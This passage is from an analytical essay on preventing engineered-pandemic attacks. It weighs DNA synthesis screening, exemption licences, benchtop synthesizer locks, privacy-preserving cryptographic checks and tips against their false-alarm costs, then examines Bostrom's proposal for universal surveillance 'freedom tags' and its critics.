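Moving the check to the supplier therefore raises the likelihood ratio. It also cuts the number of places an agency has to supervise from a million laboratories to about 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA. According to IFP, about 70% of those companies are in the United States, China and the European Union. The companies still have to judge every order, and nearly all their customers are innocent, so there will still be false alarms. But a false alarm leads first to questions about an order instead of a visit to a room.

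The IFP essay reports that a comparison lasting several months found synthetic DNA more promising than any of 200-plus other points where a government might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. Many supplies are too easy to replace. Hobbyists already make their own growth medium for bacteria from ordinary ingredients, so watching the companies that sell it would achieve little. Proposals to track AI chips from the few factories that make them rest on the same reasoning.

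Screening DNA orders at the supplier fails when the work bypasses the supplier. If a third of dangerous projects get their DNA some other way, a screening system that catches 90% of dangerous orders detects only 60% of dangerous projects. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because honest customers keep ordering.

One such route is to use material that laboratories already have. Gillum and Moritz write in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* that a typical research laboratory has tens of thousands of older DNA constructs, many with little documentation. Scientists also share constructs freely, since getting one from a colleague is often quicker and cheaper than ordering it. Gillum and Moritz, who have spent their careers running university compliance programmes, doubt that screening would be much of a barrier to a skilled and motivated adversary.

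Short strands are another problem. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, which would mean about 1,000 suppliers to supervise. It is also harder to tell what a short strand is for, and a customer can divide an order among several companies. No single company can see the whole order, so their records have to be combined. IFP reports early efforts to build a clearinghouse for this. Monrad, Janika and Tessa concluded in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (November 2026) that new methods of assembling short strands had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

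Benchtop synthesizers let users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. In 2024 the most capable enzyme-based machine on sale cost $292,000 and made strands of up to 120 letters, according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024). Forecasters consulted for that report expected companies to have sold about 92 machines that can make 1,000-letter strands by 2030, with a middle range of 17 to 297. An agency could track that few machines. But if people can assemble long DNA from short strands, the machines that make only short strands matter too, and companies have sold those since the 1980s.

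### Licensing the legitimate users

Licensing reduces the part of the false-alarm rate that comes from innocent matches. If c is the share of innocent matches that have a licence for what they are doing, then

false-alarm rate = random false-alarm rate + innocent-match rate × (1 − c)

In the running example, 90 random false alarms and 1,000 innocent matches remain after two remote checks. The table shows how many harmless laboratories would still need an inspector's visit if licensed ones were cleared automatically.

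| Innocent matches with a licence | Harmless laboratories to visit | Visits per dangerous project found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,090 | 136 |
| 50% | 590 | 74 |
| 90% | 190 | 24 |
| 99% | 100 | 13 |

Licences remove innocent matches more directly than any other remedy in this section. They would have a similar effect on DNA orders. The SecureDNA team expects about 50 denials of legitimate requests and 4 wrong denials a day. If 90% of the legitimate requests came with a licence, the daily total would fall from 54 to 9. With one malicious order a year, real threats would rise from 1 in 19,700 denials to 1 in 3,300.

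SecureDNA's licence is a digital certificate called an exemption token. Baum and colleagues describe how a laboratory gets and uses one:

1. A researcher selects the organisms or sequences the laboratory needs and sends the request to the local biosafety officer.
2. The officer approves it with a security key and a certificate from a higher authority, such as a national one. The SecureDNA Foundation issues the certificates at the top of this chain.
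3. The head of the laboratory gives each member a personal certificate.
4. A member attaches the token to an order and proves their identity with a physical key that costs $20–30, or with a one-time code.
5. The database ignores matches to the exempted hazards. For a laboratory-wide token, the supplier must ship the DNA to the laboratory's registered address.

A token can be narrow. For example, a token for ordinary influenza A doesn't cover sequences found only in the 1918 pandemic strain, which need a separate token.

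Licensing moves much of the checking to an earlier date. If each of the 1,000 innocent matches needs a 20-hour review every three years, the reviews require nearly four full-time investigators. That costs an agency little, and laboratories that apply for a licence expect questions. But a hundred million workplaces could produce 100,000 innocent matches, and many of the smallest workplaces would have nobody to handle the paperwork.

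Even universities may struggle, since Gillum and Moritz report that their biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals, who also deal with chemical safety, animal research, training and accidents. A three-person start-up may have no biosafety officer. Baum and colleagues point out that it can buy biosafety review commercially, but a large university can spread the cost of review over hundreds of laboratories. If small laboratories are slower to get licences, the remaining false alarms will fall mainly on them. A shared credential, which IFP recommends, would at least let researchers prove their legitimacy once instead of separately to each supplier.

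The other weakness is that a licence also clears a dangerous person who holds one. If licensed insiders run a fifth of dangerous projects, a system that catches 90% of the others detects 72% overall. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, who would have had a good claim to a licence, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could be tried.

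SecureDNA limits the risk by notifying the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department whenever someone uses a token to order a hazard. They know what the laboratory should be working on, so they may notice an order that doesn't fit. The safeguard is weaker if the insider runs the laboratory, and weaker still if the laboratory has only one member.

### Locks inside the machine

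A benchtop synthesizer that blocks dangerous jobs can restore some of the detection lost when work moves away from suppliers. Suppose again that a third of dangerous projects avoid suppliers, and that all of them use benchtop machines. If 80% of the machines have a lock that stops 90% of dangerous jobs, the system would stop 84% of dangerous projects instead of 60%. This assumes that people can't choose an unlocked machine. If they can, the lock helps much less, just as partial screening helps less when attackers know which companies to avoid.

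Each machine needs up-to-date information about what is dangerous, which is difficult to provide when a company keeps its machines offline to protect its secrets. IFP's report on benchtop machines describes a workaround in which the user submits the sequence from another computer, and a central server screens it and returns a digital certificate for that sequence. The user carries the certificate to the machine on a hardware token, and the machine will make only the certified sequence. SecureDNA has already built this system.

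The central server also keeps a record of refusals. A machine that did all its screening internally could refuse a job, but nobody outside would learn that the same person had tried twenty times.

Screening at the machine is cheap, since the software ran on a $50 computer in tests by Baum and colleagues. But false alarms may cause more trouble on a benchtop machine than at a company, where staff can review a strange result and ship the order anyway. If the database wrongly flags a request on a benchtop machine, the machine stays locked until its owner gets an exemption, so the lock needs either a very low false-alarm rate or a quick way to appeal.

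On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, that requires such locks. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a NIST-verified screener to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. They must also check who each customer is, report any order that the screener flags, and keep their records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST verifies.

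The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. NIST will test suppliers and screeners by trying to get dangerous orders past them, whereas the 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves.

Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This should make it riskier to try again after a refusal, but it may also create more false alarms. If a quarter of the roughly 54 daily denials that the SecureDNA team expects worldwide became reports, the authorities would receive about 4,900 a year, nearly all of them about innocent customers. The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether customers can clear up a flag before it is reported. NIST has yet to standardise the procedure.

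The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to need a federal grant, so the rule mostly binds people who were never a threat. It still has some effect on privately funded buyers, because a supplier may find it easier to screen all its customers than to separate out those with federal grants. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also expects suppliers abroad to adopt screening for access to the American market. But suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

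Machines already in laboratories are another gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on coverage in *Science*, reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, objects that the 50-letter minimum leaves out shorter strands and expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money for it.

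Congress could extend the rules to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. It would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on January 29, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

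Both bills were still pending on November 12, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A more modest bill on screening standards passed the House on July 21, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

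### Tests that reveal only the answer

Some of the harm of monitoring comes from the test itself, before any alarm. A company that sends its DNA orders to an outside screener may reveal trade secrets. The screener also has reason to keep its full list of dangerous sequences secret, because the list could help someone make them or avoid detection. SecureDNA uses cryptography to compare the order with the list without revealing the order to the screener or the list to the company.

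The simplest approach is to hash every window of DNA, which turns it into a number that nobody can directly convert back. Equal windows give equal hashes, so the two sides could compare hashes alone. But because anyone can compute the hash of any sequence, a curious screener could hash millions of known sequences and look for matches among a customer's orders.

SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that depends on a secret key, and neither the supplier nor the database holds that key. Separate computers called key servers do. In the usual construction, the calculation goes as follows:

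1. The supplier, or the benchtop machine, splits the order into windows and computes an ordinary hash M for each.
2. It picks a random number β and sends M^β to the key servers. Without β, the key servers can't work out M.
3. The key servers raise this to the secret power k and return M^(βk).
4. The supplier removes β by taking the β-th root, which leaves M^k, the keyed hash. It never learns k.
5. The supplier sends M^k to the database, which stores the keyed hashes of hazardous windows and looks for an identical one.
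6. The database replies that the order is accepted, accepted with an alert or denied, and adds a signed, dated record that the screening took place.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly recover k or β from the numbers sent. A thief who got the key, k, could test guesses about both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits k among several servers. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can do the calculation together, but two learn nothing about k. The servers replace their shares regularly, for example every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements.

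| Party | What it holds | What it learns from a harmless order |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or machine | the order itself | that nothing matched |
| Key servers | shares of the key | nothing about the sequence |
| Database | keyed hashes of hazards | the order's length, and perhaps that it shares a part with another order |

If a sequence matches a hazard, the database's operator learns which one, and so does the supplier if the hazard is public. The prototype could screen 10 billion letters a year on computers that cost about $8,000 a year, so privacy adds little to the price. The system gives less privacy to people who order by mail, because the supplier has to know the sequence to make it.

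In *The future of surveillance*, a 2018 talk, Garfinkel makes a general case for such methods. A police officer checking a bag for a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a sniffer dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. Garfinkel argues that debates about surveillance spend too much time on how much privacy to give up for security, and too little on tools that reduce the conflict between the two.

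He gives examples of computations that do the same job as the dog. Police looking for someone who robbed three banks could search the records of the phone masts nearest the banks for numbers that appear in all three sets. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of people's records to do this. With a cryptographic method published in 2014, they would learn only the one or two numbers that match. An agency could similarly find out which laboratories appear in certain purchasing, shipping and hiring records without seeing the others.

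Garfinkel says that his dog is perfectly accurate and that a less accurate dog would protect privacy less. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in 2005, when it ruled that police need no particular suspicion to have a dog sniff a car for drugs during a lawful stop. Justice David Souter dissented, partly because real dogs make mistakes. A dog with the running example's false-alarm rate would bark at 10,000 harmless bags in a million. Even a perfectly accurate dog could bark at the bag of a quarry worker who handles explosives, because the bag may carry real traces of explosives.

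A privacy-preserving test therefore does not change the base rate, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. It reduces the harm of being tested, which matters a great deal when almost everyone tested is innocent, but it does not help the people it flags. If a cryptographic search had produced Sacramento's lists of heavy electricity users, it would have protected the other customers' records, but deputies would still have come to Alfonso Nguyen's door.

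### Tips and the laboratory in Reedley

Two recent discoveries of hidden laboratories in the United States began with people who noticed something. In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that should have been empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory, where officials inspecting it in 2023 found about a thousand mice, as well as containers labelled with the names of infectious agents. The business made medical test kits, and the federal charges against the man who ran it concerned the kits, not a weapon. On January 31, 2026, after a tip, the FBI and the Las Vegas police searched a house linked to the same man and found refrigerators containing vials of unidentified liquids.

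A credible tip raises the base rate among the laboratories that investigators look at. Suppose that people report one in five dangerous laboratories in a given year and one in 10,000 harmless ones. A tip then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.0001, or 2,000, compared with 90 for the detector. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 2,000 gives odds of about 1 to 50 that a reported laboratory is dangerous.

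| Laboratories | Dangerous | Harmless | Odds that one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 999,990 | 1 to 99,999 |
| With a credible tip | 2 | 100 | 1 to 50 |
| With a tip and an alarm | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

The last row assumes that the tip and the alarm are independent, which they aren't if a neighbour and a detector both react to the same deliveries. The figures also apply only to tips from people who know something specific, unlike the Missouri trooper who wrote down everyone leaving a gardening shop.

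Tips alone would miss eight of the ten dangerous laboratories. A public appeal might bring in more tips, but also more reports made by mistake or out of spite. If it doubled the share of dangerous laboratories reported and raised the share of harmless ones reported tenfold, investigators would find two more projects by checking about 900 more innocent laboratories. That is about 450 checks for each extra project, still less than half the roughly 1,100 alarms per real project that the detector produces. Monrad and colleagues are looking for ways to pass signs of misuse from biology companies to the police, which would add reports from people who understand what they are seeing.

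Tips probably become rarer as units shrink. If each colleague who knows about a project independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, a project with ten colleagues has a 65% chance of being reported, and one with two has a 19% chance. Someone who works alone in a spare room has no colleagues who could report the project, although a neighbour, landlord or cleaner may still notice something.

The discoveries in Reedley and Las Vegas can't show how many laboratories nobody has noticed. Two discoveries suggest that about two more exist if people eventually report half of all hidden laboratories, but about 98 more if people report one in fifty. The two cases are also linked to the same man, so they are closer to one discovery than to two. A more careful operator would be harder to notice, because he would not have left a clue like the hose sticking out of the wall.

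## What happens when everyone is monitored

A careful person who works alone and needs no unusual supplies could get past suppliers' checks, never apply for a licence and give nobody a reason to call the police. To be sure of finding such a person, a monitoring system would have to watch individual people instead of laboratories. Because nobody could know in advance which people to watch, the system would have to watch all of them, about eight billion.

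The best-known argument that the world might one day need universal monitoring is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

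### Why stopping most attackers might not be enough

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If bombs were easy to make, the method would leak sooner or later, and no government could collect all the glass and batteries. The threat of punishment would stop most people, but not those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 in a population of eight billion.

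He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Causing this might take hundreds of separate attackers with easily made bombs, but one attacker would be enough with a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

Nobody can know beforehand how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology, so Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely. He concludes that halving the number of would-be attackers would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk. The same reasoning applies to catching attackers. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, and the number needed for devastation is equally likely to fall in any power of ten up to 8,000.

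| Attackers stopped | Attackers who succeed | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
| 99% | 80 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

A detection rate of 90%, which would be excellent in most monitoring programmes, removes only about a quarter of the risk. Gaps in coverage matter just as much. If countries with 1% of the world's people refused to take part, about 80 attackers would go unmonitored, and half the risk would remain even if every other country caught every attacker. Bostrom therefore argues that a world with such a technology would need extremely reliable prevention everywhere, including some way to make reluctant governments join.

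### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates universal monitoring with a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and activities. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

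He calculates that if the tag cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. More recently, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that analysing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million American cameras would cost $30 billion a year, or about $300 per camera. This covers only the AI and is already about twice the tag's whole budget per person, but he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Analysing one frame a second would cost ten times as much, but if his assumption holds, the price would fall to the same level just a year later.

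AI can also now do some of what the tag requires. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report on tools that let intelligence officers search video with ordinary sentences. They can search for two men handing over a bag, or for someone who has changed clothes several times in a day. The second search would presumably also find many people with innocent reasons to change, such as nurses, actors and people who had been to the gym.

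Bostrom presents the tag as a possibility and doesn't recommend building it. His paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance.

### False alarms among eight billion people

The paper doesn't calculate how many alarms the tags would raise, so the table below gives estimates for three false-alarm rates per person per day. It assumes that an officer spends ten minutes on each alarm and works 1,800 hours a year. The last column also assumes that a tenth of the 8,000 would-be attackers start a plot each year, which makes 800 plots.

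| False-alarm rate per person per day | False alarms a day | Officers needed | False alarms per person in 80 years | False alarms per real plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 270,000 | 29 | 3.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 270 | 0.03 | 3,700 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | fewer than 1 | 0.00003 | 4 |

Even at the highest rate, ten-minute reviews would require only one officer for every 30,000 people worldwide. But if each alarm led to a 20-hour investigation like those in the laboratory example, the highest rate would require 32 million investigators and the middle one 32,000.

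Facial recognition gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in London in a year, or about 1 in 250,000. A trial at London railway stations had a similar rate, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces, but made no correct matches, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At 1 in 250,000 per person per day, the tags would raise 32,000 false alarms daily.

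That comparison is too favourable to the tag, because matching a face to a photograph is much easier than judging what someone intends, and a street camera checks each passer-by only once. A tag that assessed one frame every ten seconds would make 8,640 assessments a day. If their errors were independent, the tag would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8.6 billion per frame to reach the middle row.

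Legitimate work that looks like preparing a weapon would add more false alarms. If 1 person in 10,000 does such work, 800,000 people could set off an alarm every working day, a hundred times as many as in the middle row of the table. Checking licences could clear most of them.

The officers would make mistakes too. Each could review about 10,800 alarms a year. At the middle rate, an officer would see around three real plots a year, and at the highest rate, an officer would see one every 340 years. If officers missed 30% of plots, as volunteers did with the rarest targets in the visual-search experiments, even a tag that never missed a plot would remove only about 13% of the risk.

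Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymous clip to 100 random people and forward it to the authorities if at least ten voted to investigate. If viewers err independently, raising the chance that each wrongly votes to investigate an innocent clip from 5% to 10% raises the share of innocent clips forwarded from about 3% to about 55%. At the highest false-alarm rate, everyone on Earth would have to watch a clip about every ten days.

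### Do high stakes excuse false alarms?

Bostrom writes that if bombs destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for "incarcerating a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have a more than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city.

Only an unusually good system would get the ratio as low as 100 false alarms to 1 real plotter. To reach that ratio at the middle rate in the table, officers would have to clear 97% of the false alarms without clearing any real plotters.

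The reasoning behind such policies applies Nesse's rule for panic to searches. A search is worthwhile if the probability of a real threat times the loss prevented exceeds the harm the search does. If a search does a thousandth as much harm as a death, then a search that could prevent one death is worthwhile when the probability of a real threat is above one in a thousand.

| Deaths prevented if the threat is real | Probability above which a search is worthwhile |
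|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1.2 billion (15% of humanity) | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

If there were only one attacker in the world, a person chosen at random would have a 1 in 8 billion chance of being that attacker. This is 150 times the probability in the last row, so the rule would justify searching everyone without any evidence. If a prison sentence is a tenth as bad as death, the probability required for imprisonment is 1 in 12 billion, so the rule would also justify imprisoning everyone. The rule must be incomplete, because it would imprison the people it is meant to protect.

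One omission is a way to know the probability. No evidence could distinguish a 1 in a trillion chance from one a thousand times smaller. By the rule of three, all eight billion people would have to go 450 years without an attempt before the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance per person fell below 1 in 1.2 trillion. Until then, someone who relied on that limit would have to keep searching. Bostrom's 1% is a far stricter test, but it also depends on accurate estimates. If officials overestimate the danger tenfold, the people they rate at 1% have a 0.1% chance of being plotters, and the policy jails 999 innocent people for each plotter.

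The rule also counts only one kind of catastrophe. A government that could watch everyone might become impossible to remove, which would be a disaster on a similar scale. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a black ball appears within 50 years, and that the tags would remove 77% of the resulting risk. The tags would then reduce the chance of devastation by 7.7 percentage points. But if those in control had a 1% chance each year of turning the tags against the public, there would be a 39% chance of that happening within 50 years. Even if the resulting tyranny were only a fifth as bad as devastation, it would cancel the whole benefit. These inputs are invented, but when both risks involve enormous losses, the size of the loss can't settle whether to use the tags, and the answer depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure.

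Finally, the rule compares a search with doing nothing. If DNA screening, licensing and better vaccines would remove 80% of a risk, the benefit of the tags is only the part of the remaining 20% that they prevent. Bostrom lists several such measures, including background checks for laboratory staff and DNA synthesis by a few closely watched providers. He also mentions giving tags only to people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". But if the list included only half the attackers, then by his own reasoning about powers of ten, tagging only the people on it would remove less than a tenth of the risk.

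### Who controls the tags, and whom they flag

The tags are affordable because they need few staff, but this also makes them easier to abuse. A secret police force that relies on human watchers needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse or leak. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance and helps governments act against opponents in advance. It adds that democracies also build such systems, such as predictive policing in the United States. Patel argues that much mass surveillance is already legal there and that the main obstacle has been a shortage of staff. He thinks that once AI removes this obstacle, only a political norm stands in the way.

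Bostrom acknowledges the danger. He would use the system only against acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the tags would record everything else too, and a government could extend the list of suspicious acts by changing the software. He writes that "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk", even if nobody intends to use it that way. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

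The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but calls the tags an extreme solution and doubts that any benefit would outweigh the harm. He would rather look for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while giving strong guarantees of liberty. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google and the NSA seem to have done so little harm with far more information than the East German secret police had. He also thinks there should be room for improvement, because most surveillance systems have lacked outside oversight and competition. But he has no design yet, and competition may be hard to arrange in surveillance, which he describes as naturally a monopoly.

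People may also change their behaviour even if no one abuses the monitoring. Bostrom expects that those who feel permanently on the record might become more guarded and conventional. Researchers who work with dangerous microbes would have particular reason to be cautious, because they would set off alarms far more often than accountants would. If biologists avoided such work, the world would have fewer vaccines and tests against the attacks that the tags are meant to prevent.

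False alarms can fall unevenly, which an average rate doesn't show. At a rate of 1 in a million, most people would never experience one, but if half of all false alarms fell on 1% of people, each of them would have one or two in a lifetime. In London, eight of the ten false facial-recognition alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time, but if 30% were, it would happen about once in 600 times.

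### Reducing the number of would-be attackers

A government could also try to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that many of them want it because of totalitarianism. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković recommends deradicalisation and warns that surveillance creates more enemies of society, which then seems to justify more surveillance.

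A novel can make this effect plausible, but we can't use it to measure how large the effect is. Bostrom's reasoning about powers of ten also implies that halving the number of attackers would remove only about 8% of the risk, and doubling it would add about as much. Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction gives us more time, and that many attacks would probably need some minimum number of people working together.

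Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid developing the destructive ones. But the map itself might be dangerous. Nielsen points out that just knowing a destructive technology is possible can be almost enough to bring it about, and says that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

### If there is no other way

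Bostrom replies to these objections that milder measures cover only some of the possible black balls. If a technology appeared that let almost anyone devastate civilisation with everyday materials, near-perfect prevention might be the only option. He concludes that fundamental changes in policing and world government "may be the only way to achieve a general ability to stabilize our civilization". He also doubts that the world could wait for the danger to appear before building the tags, because they would take years to build and a blogger might publish the method within days of its discovery. He raises the possibility of building the system early and leaving most of it unused. Ćirković accepts that something like the tags could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

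The conclusion is partly true by definition. If vaccines or controls on materials were enough to stop a technology from devastating the world, it would not count as this kind of black ball. We therefore can't tell from the argument how likely such a technology is, and Bostrom says the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

The tags might also fail even if they were necessary. Bostrom acknowledges that their success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from innocent behaviour. If a plot takes 90 days, a tag with a 10% chance of detecting it each day would catch 99.99% of such plots, provided the days were independent. If someone could make a bomb in an afternoon, the tag would have one chance to detect it. If the bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, making it might look like repairing a lamp.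 If 1 person in 100 did something similar on an ordinary day, the tags would raise 80 million false alarms, and 2.7 million officers would have to find the bomb-makers among them that same afternoon.
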